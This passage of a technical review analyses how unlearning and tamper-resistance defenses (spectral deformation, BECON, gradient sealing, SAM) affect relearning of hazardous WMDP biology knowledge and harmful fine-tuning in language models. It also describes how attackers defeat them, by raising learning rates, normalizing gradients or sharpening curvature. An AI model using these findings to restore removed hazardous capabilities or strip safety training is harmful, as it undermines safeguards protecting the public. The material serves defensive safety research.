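where θ_random is a fresh draw from the distribution that researchers use to initialize networks. Tran and Woo argue that untrained networks have high condition numbers, so moving a trained network back towards random weights should raise its condition number. Their experiments track accuracy, privacy leakage and relearning, but not the condition number.

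Tran and Woo measured relearning delay on one set of image classifiers by adding up the error rate on the forget set over 100 passes of relearning. A model trained from scratch without the forget set had a delay of 44.9, an average excess error of about 45 percentage points. The delay was 30.8 for a model unlearned with random labels, 8.4 for one unlearned with SCRUB, and 4.3 for one only fine-tuned on the retain set. Their own method generally had a long delay and stayed close to the model trained from scratch on the other measures.

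Plain erasure could explain this as well as curvature can. With α = 0.9999, the setting for the smaller image datasets, each step keeps 99.99% of the old weights. Unlearning for 100 passes over 35,000 retained images in batches of 128 would take about 27,000 steps and reduce the direct contribution of the original weights to about 7%. The method would then be close to retraining from scratch, which removes knowledge regardless of its effect on the Hessian. The relearning runs also used fixed learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ rather than the 1/λ₁ that the theorem assumes, so a larger top eigenvalue would not necessarily have slowed them.

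With Adam, the method failed to slow relearning. Tran and Woo added their noise and gradient ascent to two methods that stop the image generator Stable Diffusion from producing nude images. The delay fell from 538 to 517 for one method and from 530 to 507 for the other, so the models relearned slightly faster, although they produced fewer nude images before relearning. Tran and Woo attribute the failure to Adam, which fits, since Adam can cancel part of the curvature. They did not test language models.

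### From a weight matrix to the Hessian

Rosati and colleagues needed to raise curvature in a language model without computing its Hessian, so they used the fact that a layer's weights affect the curvature between the layers on either side. In a chain of three weights with output f = w₃w₂w₁x, the second derivative with respect to w₁ and w₃ is w₂x. Multiplying w₂ by a thousand therefore multiplies this entry of the Hessian by a thousand.

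The same holds for matrices. In many networks, the block of second derivatives for two layers is a product AWC, where W is the weight matrix of a layer between them and A and C depend on the data and the rest of the network. The largest singular value of the whole Hessian is at least as large as that of any block, which gives

$$\sigma_1(H)\;\ge\;\sigma_{r_1}(A)\,\sigma_1(W)\,\sigma_{r_2}(C)\,\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2$$

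for any choice of the indices r₁ and r₂. The cosines measure how well the direction that W stretches most lines up with the directions that A and C pass on. If one of them is zero, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

This bound applies to the Hessian of the network's output. To extend it to the Hessian of the loss, Rosati and colleagues assume the prediction errors are large and the Gauss-Newton term is small. This assumption is plausible at the start of relearning, as in the earlier case of a confidently wrong model. As the model relearns, the Gauss-Newton term can grow and partly offset the effect.

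They checked the bound on networks with layers of width four, small enough to compute the full Hessian. When the largest singular value of the chosen matrix was 1,000, the bound averaged 309 and the true value 580 for a simple feed-forward network. For a single attention layer, the averages were 261 and 1,400. Across all settings, the true value was about two to seven times the bound, and both grew roughly in proportion to the singular value.

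In another experiment, they trained slightly larger toy networks, including a two-layer transformer, and raised the singular value from 1 to 50. The number of gradient-descent steps rose with it. However, they had set the learning rate to 0.1 divided by the top singular value of the loss Hessian, so higher curvature meant smaller steps by design. The experiment shows that higher curvature increases the number of steps when the learning rate follows this rule, but it doesn't test whether the rule is necessary.

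### Scaling up and back down

Rosati and colleagues' method, spectral deformation, raises curvature without changing the model's outputs. It multiplies a weight matrix's largest singular values by a factor α and inserts a new layer next to it that divides the same directions by α. Apart from rounding errors, the two layers together compute what the original layer did. In the main experiments, they scaled the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Processing ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds.

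As in the earlier network with two weights, this changes training but not the outputs. Suppose a layer has a single weight of 0.25, and the correct output for an input of 1 is again 1. Suppose we then add a second layer with weight 1, multiply the first weight by α and divide the second by α. With the same loss as before and a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent behaves as follows.

| α | Top eigenvalue | Steps until the output reaches 0.9 |
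|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 125 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 62,500 | Diverges |

At α = 10, relearning is four times faster because the inserted weight has a larger gradient. At α = 1,000, the first step changes the output from 0.25 to about 469. A learning rate below 0.00003 would prevent this jump.

Adam does not remove the problem. Each update moves the inserted weight by about the learning rate η, and since that weight is 1/α, the relative change is roughly αη. Rosati and colleagues suggest starting with α equal to the reciprocal of the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns. If that rate is 10⁻⁶, α is a million and αη is 1, so one update would change the weight by about its own size. They found that a much smaller α is often enough.

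### Ten steps and a broken model

The main test starts from Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning with ELM, which left it with 20.4% accuracy on the held-out WMDP biology questions. Even with a multiplier of one billion, spectral deformation changed the model's scores on WMDP and four general benchmarks by at most one point. Rosati and colleagues then ran the relearning test described at the start, with AdamW and three random seeds. The table shows the average number of steps before a run stopped and the average final accuracy.

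| Learning rate | α = 1 | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 120 steps, 62% | 176 steps, 42% (some runs diverged) | 13 steps, 20% (all diverged) | 10 steps, 22% (all diverged) |
| 10⁻⁵ | 26 steps, 66% | 16 steps, 24% (all diverged) | 10 steps, 22% (all diverged) | 10 steps, 20% (all diverged) |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 steps, 65% | 10 steps, 22% (all diverged) | 10 steps, 19% (all diverged) | 10 steps, 18% (all diverged) |

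At high multipliers, the runs stop after fewer steps because perplexity has doubled, not because accuracy has passed 60%, so the lower step counts don't show faster relearning. The counts are averages of multiples of ten, so Rosati and colleagues apparently checked each model every ten steps. A count of 10 would then mean that the model had already broken down by the first check. They treat this breakdown as a success for the defense, because someone retraining a model wants a working model at the end.

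A Llama-3 model without any unlearning answered 51% of the biology questions correctly before training. After ten steps of training on biology questions with a multiplier of one million, it scored between 20% and 26%, around chance level. Training destroyed knowledge that the model had, so the unlearned model's low scores after ten steps cannot show that its knowledge was hard to recover.

Only one run in the table looks like slow relearning. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a multiplier of 1,000, the runs averaged 176 steps with a standard deviation of 288, which fits two runs that stopped after 10 steps and one that continued for the full 510. The average accuracy and its spread imply that no run ended above about 54%, so the long run did worse in 510 steps than the unmodified model did in 120. This single seed is very little evidence for a relation between curvature and step count.

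A better test would be to lower the learning rate until training was stable again and then count the steps needed to relearn. Rosati and colleagues did not go below 10⁻⁶, because at lower rates even models without spectral deformation failed to relearn within 510 steps. Their strategy relies on there being a lowest useful rate. If the highest stable rate is below it, no rate works within a reasonable number of steps. For language models, they have shown that the highest stable rate can fall below the lowest useful one, but not that the number of steps grows smoothly with curvature.

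### Faster before it fails

Moderate multipliers can speed up training, as in the example with a single weight. When Rosati and colleagues retrained the ELM model with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the singular values of each update, retraining took 316 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. With a multiplier of 1,000, it took 140 steps on average, though the number varied widely between seeds. With a multiplier of 100,000, every run diverged.

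The effect was larger when they fine-tuned a Llama-3.1 model to answer harmful requests. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the unmodified model took 293 steps to pass the 60% threshold, while the model with a multiplier of 1,000 took 33. The small spread in the latter's final scores means all three seeds passed, although perplexity doubled in at least one. A multiplier that is too small can therefore make a model easier to misuse. Rosati and colleagues say that small multipliers are not meant to provide resistance. They also used the same acceleration against other unlearned models, in a test discussed later.

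The relation between curvature and relearning thus reverses as the multiplier grows, at least for some optimizers and learning rates, and the turning point depends on both. In the AdamW relearning runs on the ELM model, every combination with αη of 0.0025 or more diverged for all seeds, while the one modified setting below that, at 0.001, had mixed results. These comparisons use the multiplier as a stand-in for curvature. Rosati and colleagues infer the rise in curvature from their bound because analyzing the Hessian exactly is not feasible for models of this size.

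### Resistance without forgetting

Spectral deformation uses no forget set and removes no knowledge. It also works about equally well whether or not the model has been unlearned. With a multiplier of 10,000 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, both the ELM model and the Llama-3 model without unlearning diverged within ten steps for every seed, and both ended at about 21% accuracy.

High curvature can therefore cause resistance to retraining, but it does not measure forgetting. A very high top eigenvalue might correctly predict that ordinary fine-tuning will fail on a model that still retains all the information in the forget set. This is the kind of case Deeb and Roger had in mind when they objected to counting steps. Raising the curvature of the same model before unlearning, and comparing the two, would expose the problem because both would resist retraining.

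The method also hinders all training, including harmless training such as adapting the model to a new language. Zheng and colleagues could avoid hindering the pre-training task because their linear setting let them shape the curvature for each dataset separately. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future work could do something similar by matching particular singular values to particular data, but they have not tried it. They recommend spectral deformation for preventing accidents, such as fine-tuning that unintentionally removes a model's safety training. It offers much less protection against a deliberate attacker. They prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training using resources that grow linearly with model size.

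## Small gradients and plateaus around the unlearned model

Unless the learning rate is close to the stability limit, curvature has little effect on the first relearning update. In the quadratic approximation, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η lowers the forget loss by

$$L(\theta)-L(\theta-\eta g)\;\approx\;\eta\,\lVert g\rVert^2\left(1-\tfrac12\,\eta\,\lambda_{\mathrm{dir}}\right)$$

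where g is the gradient and λ_dir is the curvature along it. At a tenth of the limit 2/λ_dir, curvature reduces this drop by 10%. A gradient norm ten times smaller reduces it by 99%. A developer could therefore try to slow relearning by leaving the unlearned model on a plateau, where the forget loss is high and its gradient norm is small.

### Same outputs, different slopes

Ordinary unlearning lowers the skill but does not constrain the gradient of the forget loss. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gain in the forbidden skill from one small update is at most proportional to η times the length of the gradient's component along directions that affect the skill.

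Their example is essentially the earlier network with output w · max(0, ux). If w = 0, the output is zero for every positive u, so these networks all seem to have forgotten equally well. But for x = 1 and a target output of 1, the gradient norm equals u. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 gives the following results.

| u at the start | Gradient norm | Top eigenvalue | Output after one step | Steps until the output reaches 0.9 |
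|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.62 | 0.01 | about 150 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.0001 | about 410 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.000001 | about 640 |

A gradient 100 times smaller makes the first step 10,000 times less effective, but relearning takes only about four times as many steps. The plateau is a saddle, with a negative eigenvalue close to −1 in the two lower rows. The weights move away from it about 1% faster with each step, so their speed grows tenfold in 231 steps. Each further tenfold cut in the gradient therefore adds only about 230 steps.

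A defense that controls only the first step can thus lose most of its effect later. *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that aims to control the whole run by making each harmful update smaller than the one before. If every update were at most 90% as long as the previous one, the weights could never move further than ten times the length of the first update.

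A small gradient doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, and neither does a particular top eigenvalue, because rescaling the layers changes both without changing the loss. *WARP* (2025) uses such loss-preserving changes to lower the gradient norm on the forget set and protect unlearned models from privacy attacks.

### Bounds that include the gradient

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, by Nguyen, Le and colleagues, extends the condition-number account of Zheng and colleagues. That account gives only an upper limit on the remaining error, so it guarantees fast training at a suitable learning rate when the condition number is near 1 but never guarantees slow training.

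A guarantee of slowness needs a lower limit on the remaining loss. Write κ for the condition number and L* for the lowest possible loss. For κ above 2 and a learning rate between 1/(κσ_max) and 2/σ_max, they derive

$$L(\theta_{t+1})-L^*\;\ge\;\Big(1-\tfrac1\kappa\Big)^{3(t+1)}\big(L(\theta_0)-L^*\big)\;-\;c\sum_{i=0}^{t}\Big(1-\tfrac1\kappa\Big)^{3(t-i)}\lVert\nabla L(\theta_i)\rVert^2$$

with c = (η − 1/(κσ_max))(1 − 1/κ²). (The paper prints the sum from i = 1, but the proof requires i = 0, which brings in the gradient at the starting weights.) The first term shrinks more slowly when κ is large, and the second subtracts less when the gradients along the path are small. A similar bound covers lower learning rates.

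The bound distinguishes two cases that the condition number cannot. In the earlier quadratic, the curvatures are 1,000 and 1, the learning rate is 0.001 and the weights start one unit from the minimum. If the lost skill lies along the gentle direction, the bound rules out full recovery for about 400 steps, and cutting the loss a hundredfold actually takes 2,302. If the skill lies along the steep direction, the initial gradient is a thousand times larger and the bound is negative after one step. The bound then guarantees nothing, which is correct because one step is enough for full recovery.

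In this example, we can bound the number of steps without the condition number. A gradient step cannot lower a convex loss by more than η‖g‖², and the gradient norm never grows at learning rates below 2/σ_max. Lowering the loss by D therefore takes at least D/(η‖g₀‖²) steps, where g₀ is the gradient at the start. Along the gentle direction, this bound is 495 steps, slightly more than the longer formula gives.

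Both guarantees rest on strong assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction at every point, and that training uses plain gradient descent on the full dataset. The two-weight network breaks the first assumption. For u = 0.1, the simple bound would give 4,950 steps, but relearning takes about 410 because the gradient grows as the weights leave the saddle. The forget loss of a language model very likely has directions of negative curvature too, so the bounds motivate a method but don't guarantee that it works.

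Under the same assumptions, a small gradient does not necessarily mean that the model has almost relearned the skill. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the loss can exceed its minimum by as much as ‖g‖²/(2σ_min), so a small gradient guarantees a small gap only when σ_min is not tiny. With a gradient norm of 0.1 and σ_min = 0.001, the loss could still be 5 above its minimum.

### BECON term by term

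Their method, BECON, adds three terms to the loss that the developer already minimizes:

$$L_{\mathrm{base}}+\lambda_1L_{\mathrm{plateau}}+\lambda_2\min_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2-\lambda_3\max_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2$$

In their main experiments, L_base trains the model to refuse harmful requests. For unlearning, it is NPO plus a retain loss.

The plateau term simulates one step of an attack. It moves the model's parameters a distance ρ down the gradient of the harmful loss, measures how far that loss falls, and penalizes the fall. For small ρ, the penalty is about ρ times the gradient norm. The term gives more weight to examples whose loss changes most under the step. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) had already used this penalty, without weighting the examples, to protect a model's refusals from harmful fine-tuning.

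For gradient ascent, the unweighted plateau term with λ₁ = 1 turns the objective into SAM. Write v for the gradient of the forget loss scaled to length one. SAM minimizes the left side of

$$-L(\theta-\rho v)\;=\;-L(\theta)+\big[L(\theta)-L(\theta-\rho v)\big]$$

and the bracket is the plateau term. One line of work presents this penalty as a search for flat regions and the other as a search for plateaus, but here they are the same objective.

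When SAM is used with NPO, it penalizes the gradient of the NPO loss, which can shrink while the forget loss stays steep. If BECON's harmful loss is the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set, as in the main experiments, its plateau term acts directly on the gradient that relearning follows.

The other two terms aim to raise the condition number. BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into groups and computes a gradient g_k for each. These gradients give an estimate of the Gauss-Newton matrix. Up to a constant factor, the estimate's largest eigenvalue is at least the largest ‖g_k‖², and its smallest nonzero eigenvalue is at most the smallest ‖g_k‖². BECON therefore pushes the largest squared norm up and the smallest one down.

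### A curvature proxy made of gradients

This proxy makes it hard to separate curvature from steepness. Raising the largest ‖g_k‖² makes the loss steeper on some examples, which the plateau term is meant to prevent. Nguyen and colleagues give the two condition-number terms equal weight, so together they reward a wide spread of gradient norms. In the unlearning experiment, each batch holds four examples in two groups, and the terms reduce to a reward for the difference between two squared gradient norms.

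The estimate is less reliable at the lower end of the spectrum. The estimated matrix has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are groups, so at most four in the main experiments and two in the unlearning experiment. Its smallest nonzero eigenvalue can be far larger than the curvature along the flattest directions in a space of millions of weights.

The estimate also requires labels sampled from the model's own predictions, but the implementation uses the true labels. This can greatly overstate curvature where the model is confidently wrong, as an unlearned model may be on its forget set. Nguyen and colleagues also tried sampled labels and their results differed by at most 1.7 points, but they tested this only for harmful fine-tuning.

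They did check actual singular values in one adapter matrix, in the last block of Qwen3-0.6B. The largest singular value rose and the smallest fell during training with BECON. So training on the proxy can change curvature in the intended direction, at least in one matrix of a small model.

### Which term does the work

Nguyen and colleagues tested the terms separately on harmful fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest from a harmless task. The harmless task was GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SST2 (film reviews) or AGNEWS (news articles). The harmful score is the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a classifier flags as harmful.

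| Training before the attack | GSM8K | SST2 | AGNEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 23.94 | 36.29 | 34.57 |
| With condition-number terms | 20.13 | 12.49 | 13.59 |
| With plateau term | 10.40 | 13.07 | 15.93 |
| With both | 3.72 | 11.16 | 13.59 |

They highlight the GSM8K results, where the plateau term helps far more than the condition-number terms and combining them works best. (A second comparison in the paper gives 8.92 for the plateau term alone on GSM8K.) On the other two tasks, the condition-number terms alone do slightly better than the plateau term alone, and on AGNEWS adding the plateau term to them brings no improvement. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the condition-number terms alone beat the full method, scoring 3.05 against 4.77 (lower is better).

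These results don't show that steepness generally matters more than curvature. They also don't show that curvature causes the benefit of the condition-number terms, since those terms act on gradient norms. When Nguyen and colleagues adapted Zheng and colleagues' original penalties to Llama-2-7B, the harmful score was higher on all three tasks than with refusal training alone.

The ablation doesn't test relearning either, because the model had learned to refuse without losing any knowledge. The score was also measured after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, without counting the steps.

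### BECON against relearning

Nguyen and colleagues compared NPO with and without all three BECON terms on Zephyr-7B. They unlearned the WMDP biology text for 250 steps, then retrained on examples from the same forget set at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, with four examples per update. They report one minus the accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, so a higher score means more forgetting.

| | Before relearning | After three epochs | After 60 examples |
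|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| NPO with BECON | about 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Three epochs (passes through the relearning examples) raise plain NPO's accuracy from 26% to 51%, while the BECON model stays at 26%. After 60 examples, plain NPO reaches 63% and the BECON model reaches 36%. A single pass over 60 examples is only 15 updates, so the test covers the start of relearning, where a small gradient should help most.

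The gap is larger than the one Fan and colleagues found with SAM, but the two tests are not equivalent. After three passes, plain NPO recovered to 63% in their test and to 51% in this one. Nguyen and colleagues did not run SAM in the same test.

They also did not test the terms separately for unlearning, so the result could come from a smaller gradient, a changed spectrum or more thorough forgetting. General damage to the model could also explain it, and WMDP accuracy cannot rule that out. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* describes unlearned Llama-3.1-8B models that recovered little because their general behavior had already collapsed.

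### Longer training and higher learning rates

The protection fades as the attacker trains for longer or raises the learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B only on harmful examples, using adapters and AdamW. They varied the number of epochs in one set of runs and the learning rate in another. The two sets appear to share a run of five epochs at 10⁻⁵, so they can go in one table.

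| Epochs | Learning rate | Epochs × rate | Harmful score, BECON | Harmful score, Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| 50 | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 50.2 | 48.8 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 10 × 10⁻⁴ | 52.5 | 51.9 |
| 5 | 10⁻³ | 50 × 10⁻⁴ | 54.5 | 56.2 |

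The harmful score depends almost entirely on the product of epochs and learning rate. Five epochs at 10⁻⁴ do about as much damage as 50 epochs at 10⁻⁵. Runs at high learning rates neither failed nor fell behind, even at 10⁻³, which suggests that high curvature did not limit the usable learning rate. An attacker can therefore make up for the slow start by raising the learning rate, without taking more steps.

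The score also stays low for ten epochs and then climbs steeply. This could mean that the weights are leaving a plateau, but a score based on a classifier's yes-or-no decisions could produce a similar jump. Booster, which has no condition-number terms, follows nearly the same course as BECON, so those terms add little in this setting. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

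### Why Adam weakens the argument

In plain gradient descent, a gradient ten times smaller makes the step ten times shorter and the slope ten times gentler, so the loss falls a hundred times less. Adam's first update is about the same length for both gradients, so only the slope changes and the loss falls ten times less.

The difference grows over a whole run. Suppose both weights of the small network move by 0.01 at every step in the direction that lowers the loss, which is a simplified version of Adam. The output then reaches 0.9 in 58 steps from u = 1, 91 from u = 0.1 and 95 from u = 0.01. Gradient descent needed about 150, 410 and 640 steps from the same starting points.

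An attacker could also rescale the gradient directly. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) does this during unlearning, where gradient norms shrink late in the run and slow progress. It divides each gradient by its overall norm to keep the updates at constant strength. The same division would work in a relearning run.

A plateau can still slow Adam in two ways. If the loss is also nearly flat further out, the weights have to move farther. If the average gradient is small compared with its variation between batches, much of each update is noise. The first explanation fits the table above, because Adam covers roughly a fixed distance per unit of learning rate.

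Because Nguyen and colleagues used AdamW in their harmful fine-tuning runs, the protection they measured there cannot come simply from shorter steps, and their bounds for gradient descent do not explain it. They don't name the optimizer for the relearning test, so the reason for BECON's advantage in that test is less clear.

Li, Wang and colleagues test small gradients under AdamW more directly. Their method finds gates in the feed-forward layers that respond when a copy of the model learns the forbidden material. It then pushes the inputs of these gates down until the gates' slopes approach zero, which blocks part of the gradient. In Qwen3.5-2B, this cut the average slope of the chosen gates by about 23% on the text the attacker would use.

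They then trained each model for ten epochs on facts about invented authors that it had never seen, and measured the share of an answer, counted back from its end, that the model predicts without error. This score rose from 3.4% to 5.4% in the sealed model, from 4.7% to 5.5% after NPO with SAM, and from 6.0% to 6.9% with no defense. The sealed model had the lowest score throughout but gained the most, and Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show slower learning.

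They also retrained Zephyr-7B models on WMDP biology documents. After 125 AdamW updates at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy was 65.4% with no defense, 36.4% after NPO, 38.5% after NPO with SAM and 34.1% after sealing. With one run per method, sealing the gradient improved on plain NPO by about two points, and adding SAM did not improve on it.

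## Relearning steps compared across unlearned models

The results for SAM, spectral deformation and BECON come from separate experiments, so their numbers are hard to compare. Rosati and colleagues ran the same relearning test on nine Llama models with eight billion weights each. Other groups had released these models after unlearning them or protecting them against retraining. Rosati and colleagues examined the models' weights and gradients and tested what happens when curvature rises, but they did not measure the Hessian's eigenvalues in this comparison.

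### Nine models at five learning rates

This is the WMDP relearning test described at the start, with a target of 60% accuracy and a limit of 510 steps. Four of the methods have not been described yet. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not use the original model as a reference. RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, and RR pushes them away from their original directions.

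The table gives average step counts over three seeds. Where a model ran to the limit, the final accuracy follows in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy before | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RR | 25% | 300 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 26% | 510 (56%) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
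| RepNoise | 33% | 510 (47%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| SimNPO | 34% | 510 (50%) | 63 | 43 | 40 | 30 |
| NPO | 28% | 510 (51%) | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 28% | 510 (46%) | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29% | 510 (31%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| GradDiff | 23% | 510 (44%) | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |

The learning rate affects the number of relearning steps more than the unlearning method does. At 10⁻⁵, the nine models take between 23 and 70 steps, a threefold range, while RMU goes from more than 510 steps to 23 as the learning rate rises. The order of the models also changes with the learning rate. RepNoise relearns faster than SimNPO at 5 × 10⁻⁶ but slightly slower at 3 × 10⁻⁵. A developer who tested only the lowest rate would conclude that seven of the nine models resist relearning.

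Accuracy before relearning explains little of the difference in how many steps the models need to relearn. ELM starts with the lowest accuracy and relearns fastest at most of the learning rates, while GradDiff starts almost as low and is among the slowest. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between starting accuracy and relearning steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ is about 0.2.

Comparing NPO with and without SAM is the closest thing here to a test of flatness, because the two models differ mainly in the smoothing. The SAM model takes slightly longer to relearn, with 73 steps against 66 at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 43 against 40 at 10⁻⁵. The counts are multiples of ten, and the reported averages and spreads at 5 × 10⁻⁶ fit runs of 60, 60 and 80 steps for NPO and 60, 80 and 80 for the SAM model, so one run would account for the whole difference at that rate. At 10⁻⁶ neither model recovers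 within the limit, but the SAM model ends five points lower. SAM may therefore slow relearning slightly, but by much less than the accuracy gaps in Fan and colleagues' tests would suggest. Fan and colleagues retrained on forget-set text after a fixed amount of unlearning, whereas this test involves training directly on questions in the format of the final exam.

Some averages also combine very different runs. GradDiff averaged 223 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with a standard deviation of 248, which is consistent with two runs of about 80 steps and one that reached the limit.

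### Adding up the learning rate

The step counts understate how much the models differ, because the learning rate was not constant. Rosati and colleagues describe a schedule that raises the rate linearly over the first tenth of training, which is 51 steps here. Most runs at the higher learning rates ended before the rate reached its nominal value. During this warm-up, the sum of the learning rates grows roughly with the square of the step count, so the sum for a 40-step run is about four times that for a 20-step run.

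The next table shows that sum in millionths, estimated from the average step counts. The estimates assume that the rate falls linearly to zero after the warm-up, as it usually does in such schedules.

| Model | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| RMU | 80 | 90 | 90 | 160 |
| NPO | 200 | 170 | 160 | 620 |
| NPO with SAM | 240 | 170 | 180 | 1,120 |
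| TAR | 470 | 400 | 400 | 1,210 |

At learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the learning rate summed over the steps needed to retrain a model is roughly constant for that model. By this measure, RMU is about twice as hard to retrain as the model without unlearning, NPO four or five times as hard, and TAR more than ten times. Under Adam, this sum is roughly the distance the weights have to move. In this range, the models seem to differ in that distance, and there is no sign that high curvature is limiting the learning rate.

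At 3 × 10⁻⁵ the totals rise for all four treated models in the table, so much of the extra learning rate is wasted. Overshooting in sharply curved directions or noise from small batches could cause this. Rosati and colleagues report that training became unstable at rates above this one. The rise is largest for NPO with SAM, to about six times its total at 10⁻⁵. If SAM had flattened the forget loss in the directions that limit training, that model should have tolerated a high rate better than plain NPO. The result is weak evidence that SAM did not do this, since there are only three seeds per model.

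The lowest rate doesn't fit the pattern either. A full run at 10⁻⁶ adds up to about 255 millionths, nearly three times what RMU needed at higher rates, yet RMU still fell short of 60%. Rounding could be one reason, since an update of 10⁻⁶ is too small to change most weights if the run stores them in a common 16-bit format. A model that seems to resist relearning at 10⁻⁶ may do so only because the steps are so small.

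### Ordinary weights and large first gradients

Rosati and colleagues then asked whether these methods work by raising curvature, as spectral deformation does. They computed the singular values of each layer's weight matrix and found them almost unchanged from the original model. No matrix in any unlearned model had a singular value above about 15. They conclude that the methods do not slow training by inflating the weights, which is plausible, since ordinary training with a retain loss does not reward inflating them.

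At the start of relearning, the gradient norm was often larger in the unlearned models than in the original. In runs where they resisted relearning, models unlearned with RepNoise, NPO and GradDiff later entered a phase in which the gradient was small and the loss hardly changed. These models therefore do not begin on a plateau, which is the starting point BECON's plateau term is designed to create, but they can reach one during training.

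The question format may contribute to this. If unlearning leaves a model unable to answer with one of the four letters, its loss starts very high and can fall quickly as the model learns to produce letters. The loss would then settle near log 4 ≈ 1.39, the value for guessing evenly among four answers, until the model starts to learn which answers are right. If so, the large first gradient comes mostly from the answer format and indicates little about the lost knowledge.

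Rosati and colleagues suggest that unlearning arranges the model's activations so that the relearning gradient lies along weakly curved directions, without changing how strongly the weights stretch their inputs overall. Suppose a layer multiplies one feature by 10 and another by 1, and the forgotten skill depends only on the first feature. For a squared-error loss and an input of 1, the curvature with respect to the next layer's weights is 100. If the two factors are swapped, the layer's singular values are still 10 and 1, but the curvature for that skill drops to 1, so the skill now lies along the weakly curved direction in the earlier two-direction example. Other skills may still depend on the strongly stretched feature, and they limit how far the learning rate can rise.

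In this small example, the gradient shrinks along with the curvature, by a factor of ten for the same prediction error. The larger gradients that Rosati and colleagues measured would then have to come from much larger errors or from another source, such as the answer format. Their explanation could still be right, but the gradient norms do not confirm it.

The weight spectra can't confirm it either, because they are only a proxy for the Hessian of the forget loss. The bound that relates them to the Hessian has other terms that depend on the data and the other layers, and unlearning can change those terms. The Hessian also depends on the loss itself. In the earlier network with output w · max(0, ux), both weights equal to 1 and an input of 1, the top eigenvalue is 2 when the correct output is 1. Changing the correct output to 5 raises the top eigenvalue to 4 and lowers the other from 0 to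 −2, even though the weights and their singular values stay the same. Unlearned models with ordinary weight spectra could therefore have very different top eigenvalues on the forget set.

Rosati and colleagues also found that, for most methods, larger batches and averaging gradients over several batches did little to weaken the resistance to retraining. Both would have weakened it if the methods worked by making the gradient noisier, so that gradients from small batches pointed in unreliable directions.

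### Mild sharpening

If unlearned models resist retraining because the relearning gradient lies in flat directions, raising the curvature should speed up relearning. Rosati and colleagues tested this with spectral deformation well below the strength at which training diverges.

The step counts without sharpening match those at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so that was presumably the rate used. The last column repeats the earlier results for ordinary models at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

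| Model | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ after mild sharpening | 5 × 10⁻⁶, no sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| RMU | 510 (57%) | 23 | 40 |
| RepNoise | 510 (46%) | 26 | 40 |
| SimNPO | 510 (52%) | 56 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 510 (41%) | 70 | 73 |
| NPO | 510 (55%) | 73 | 66 |
| TAR | 510 (30%) | 70 (some runs diverged) | 126 |
| GradDiff | 510 (41%) | 196 | 223 |

Relearning ran to the step limit on all seven unlearned or protected models before sharpening, but stopped after an average of 23 to 196 steps afterwards. Six of the models passed 60% accuracy on average. TAR averaged only 51%, because perplexity doubled in at least one run. Rosati and colleagues take the results as support for their explanation and as a sign that resistance based on flat directions is fragile.

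Over this range, changing the weights to raise curvature made every model train faster. This contradicts a simple version of the prediction that higher curvature means slower relearning, and agrees better with the view that flatness slows relearning.

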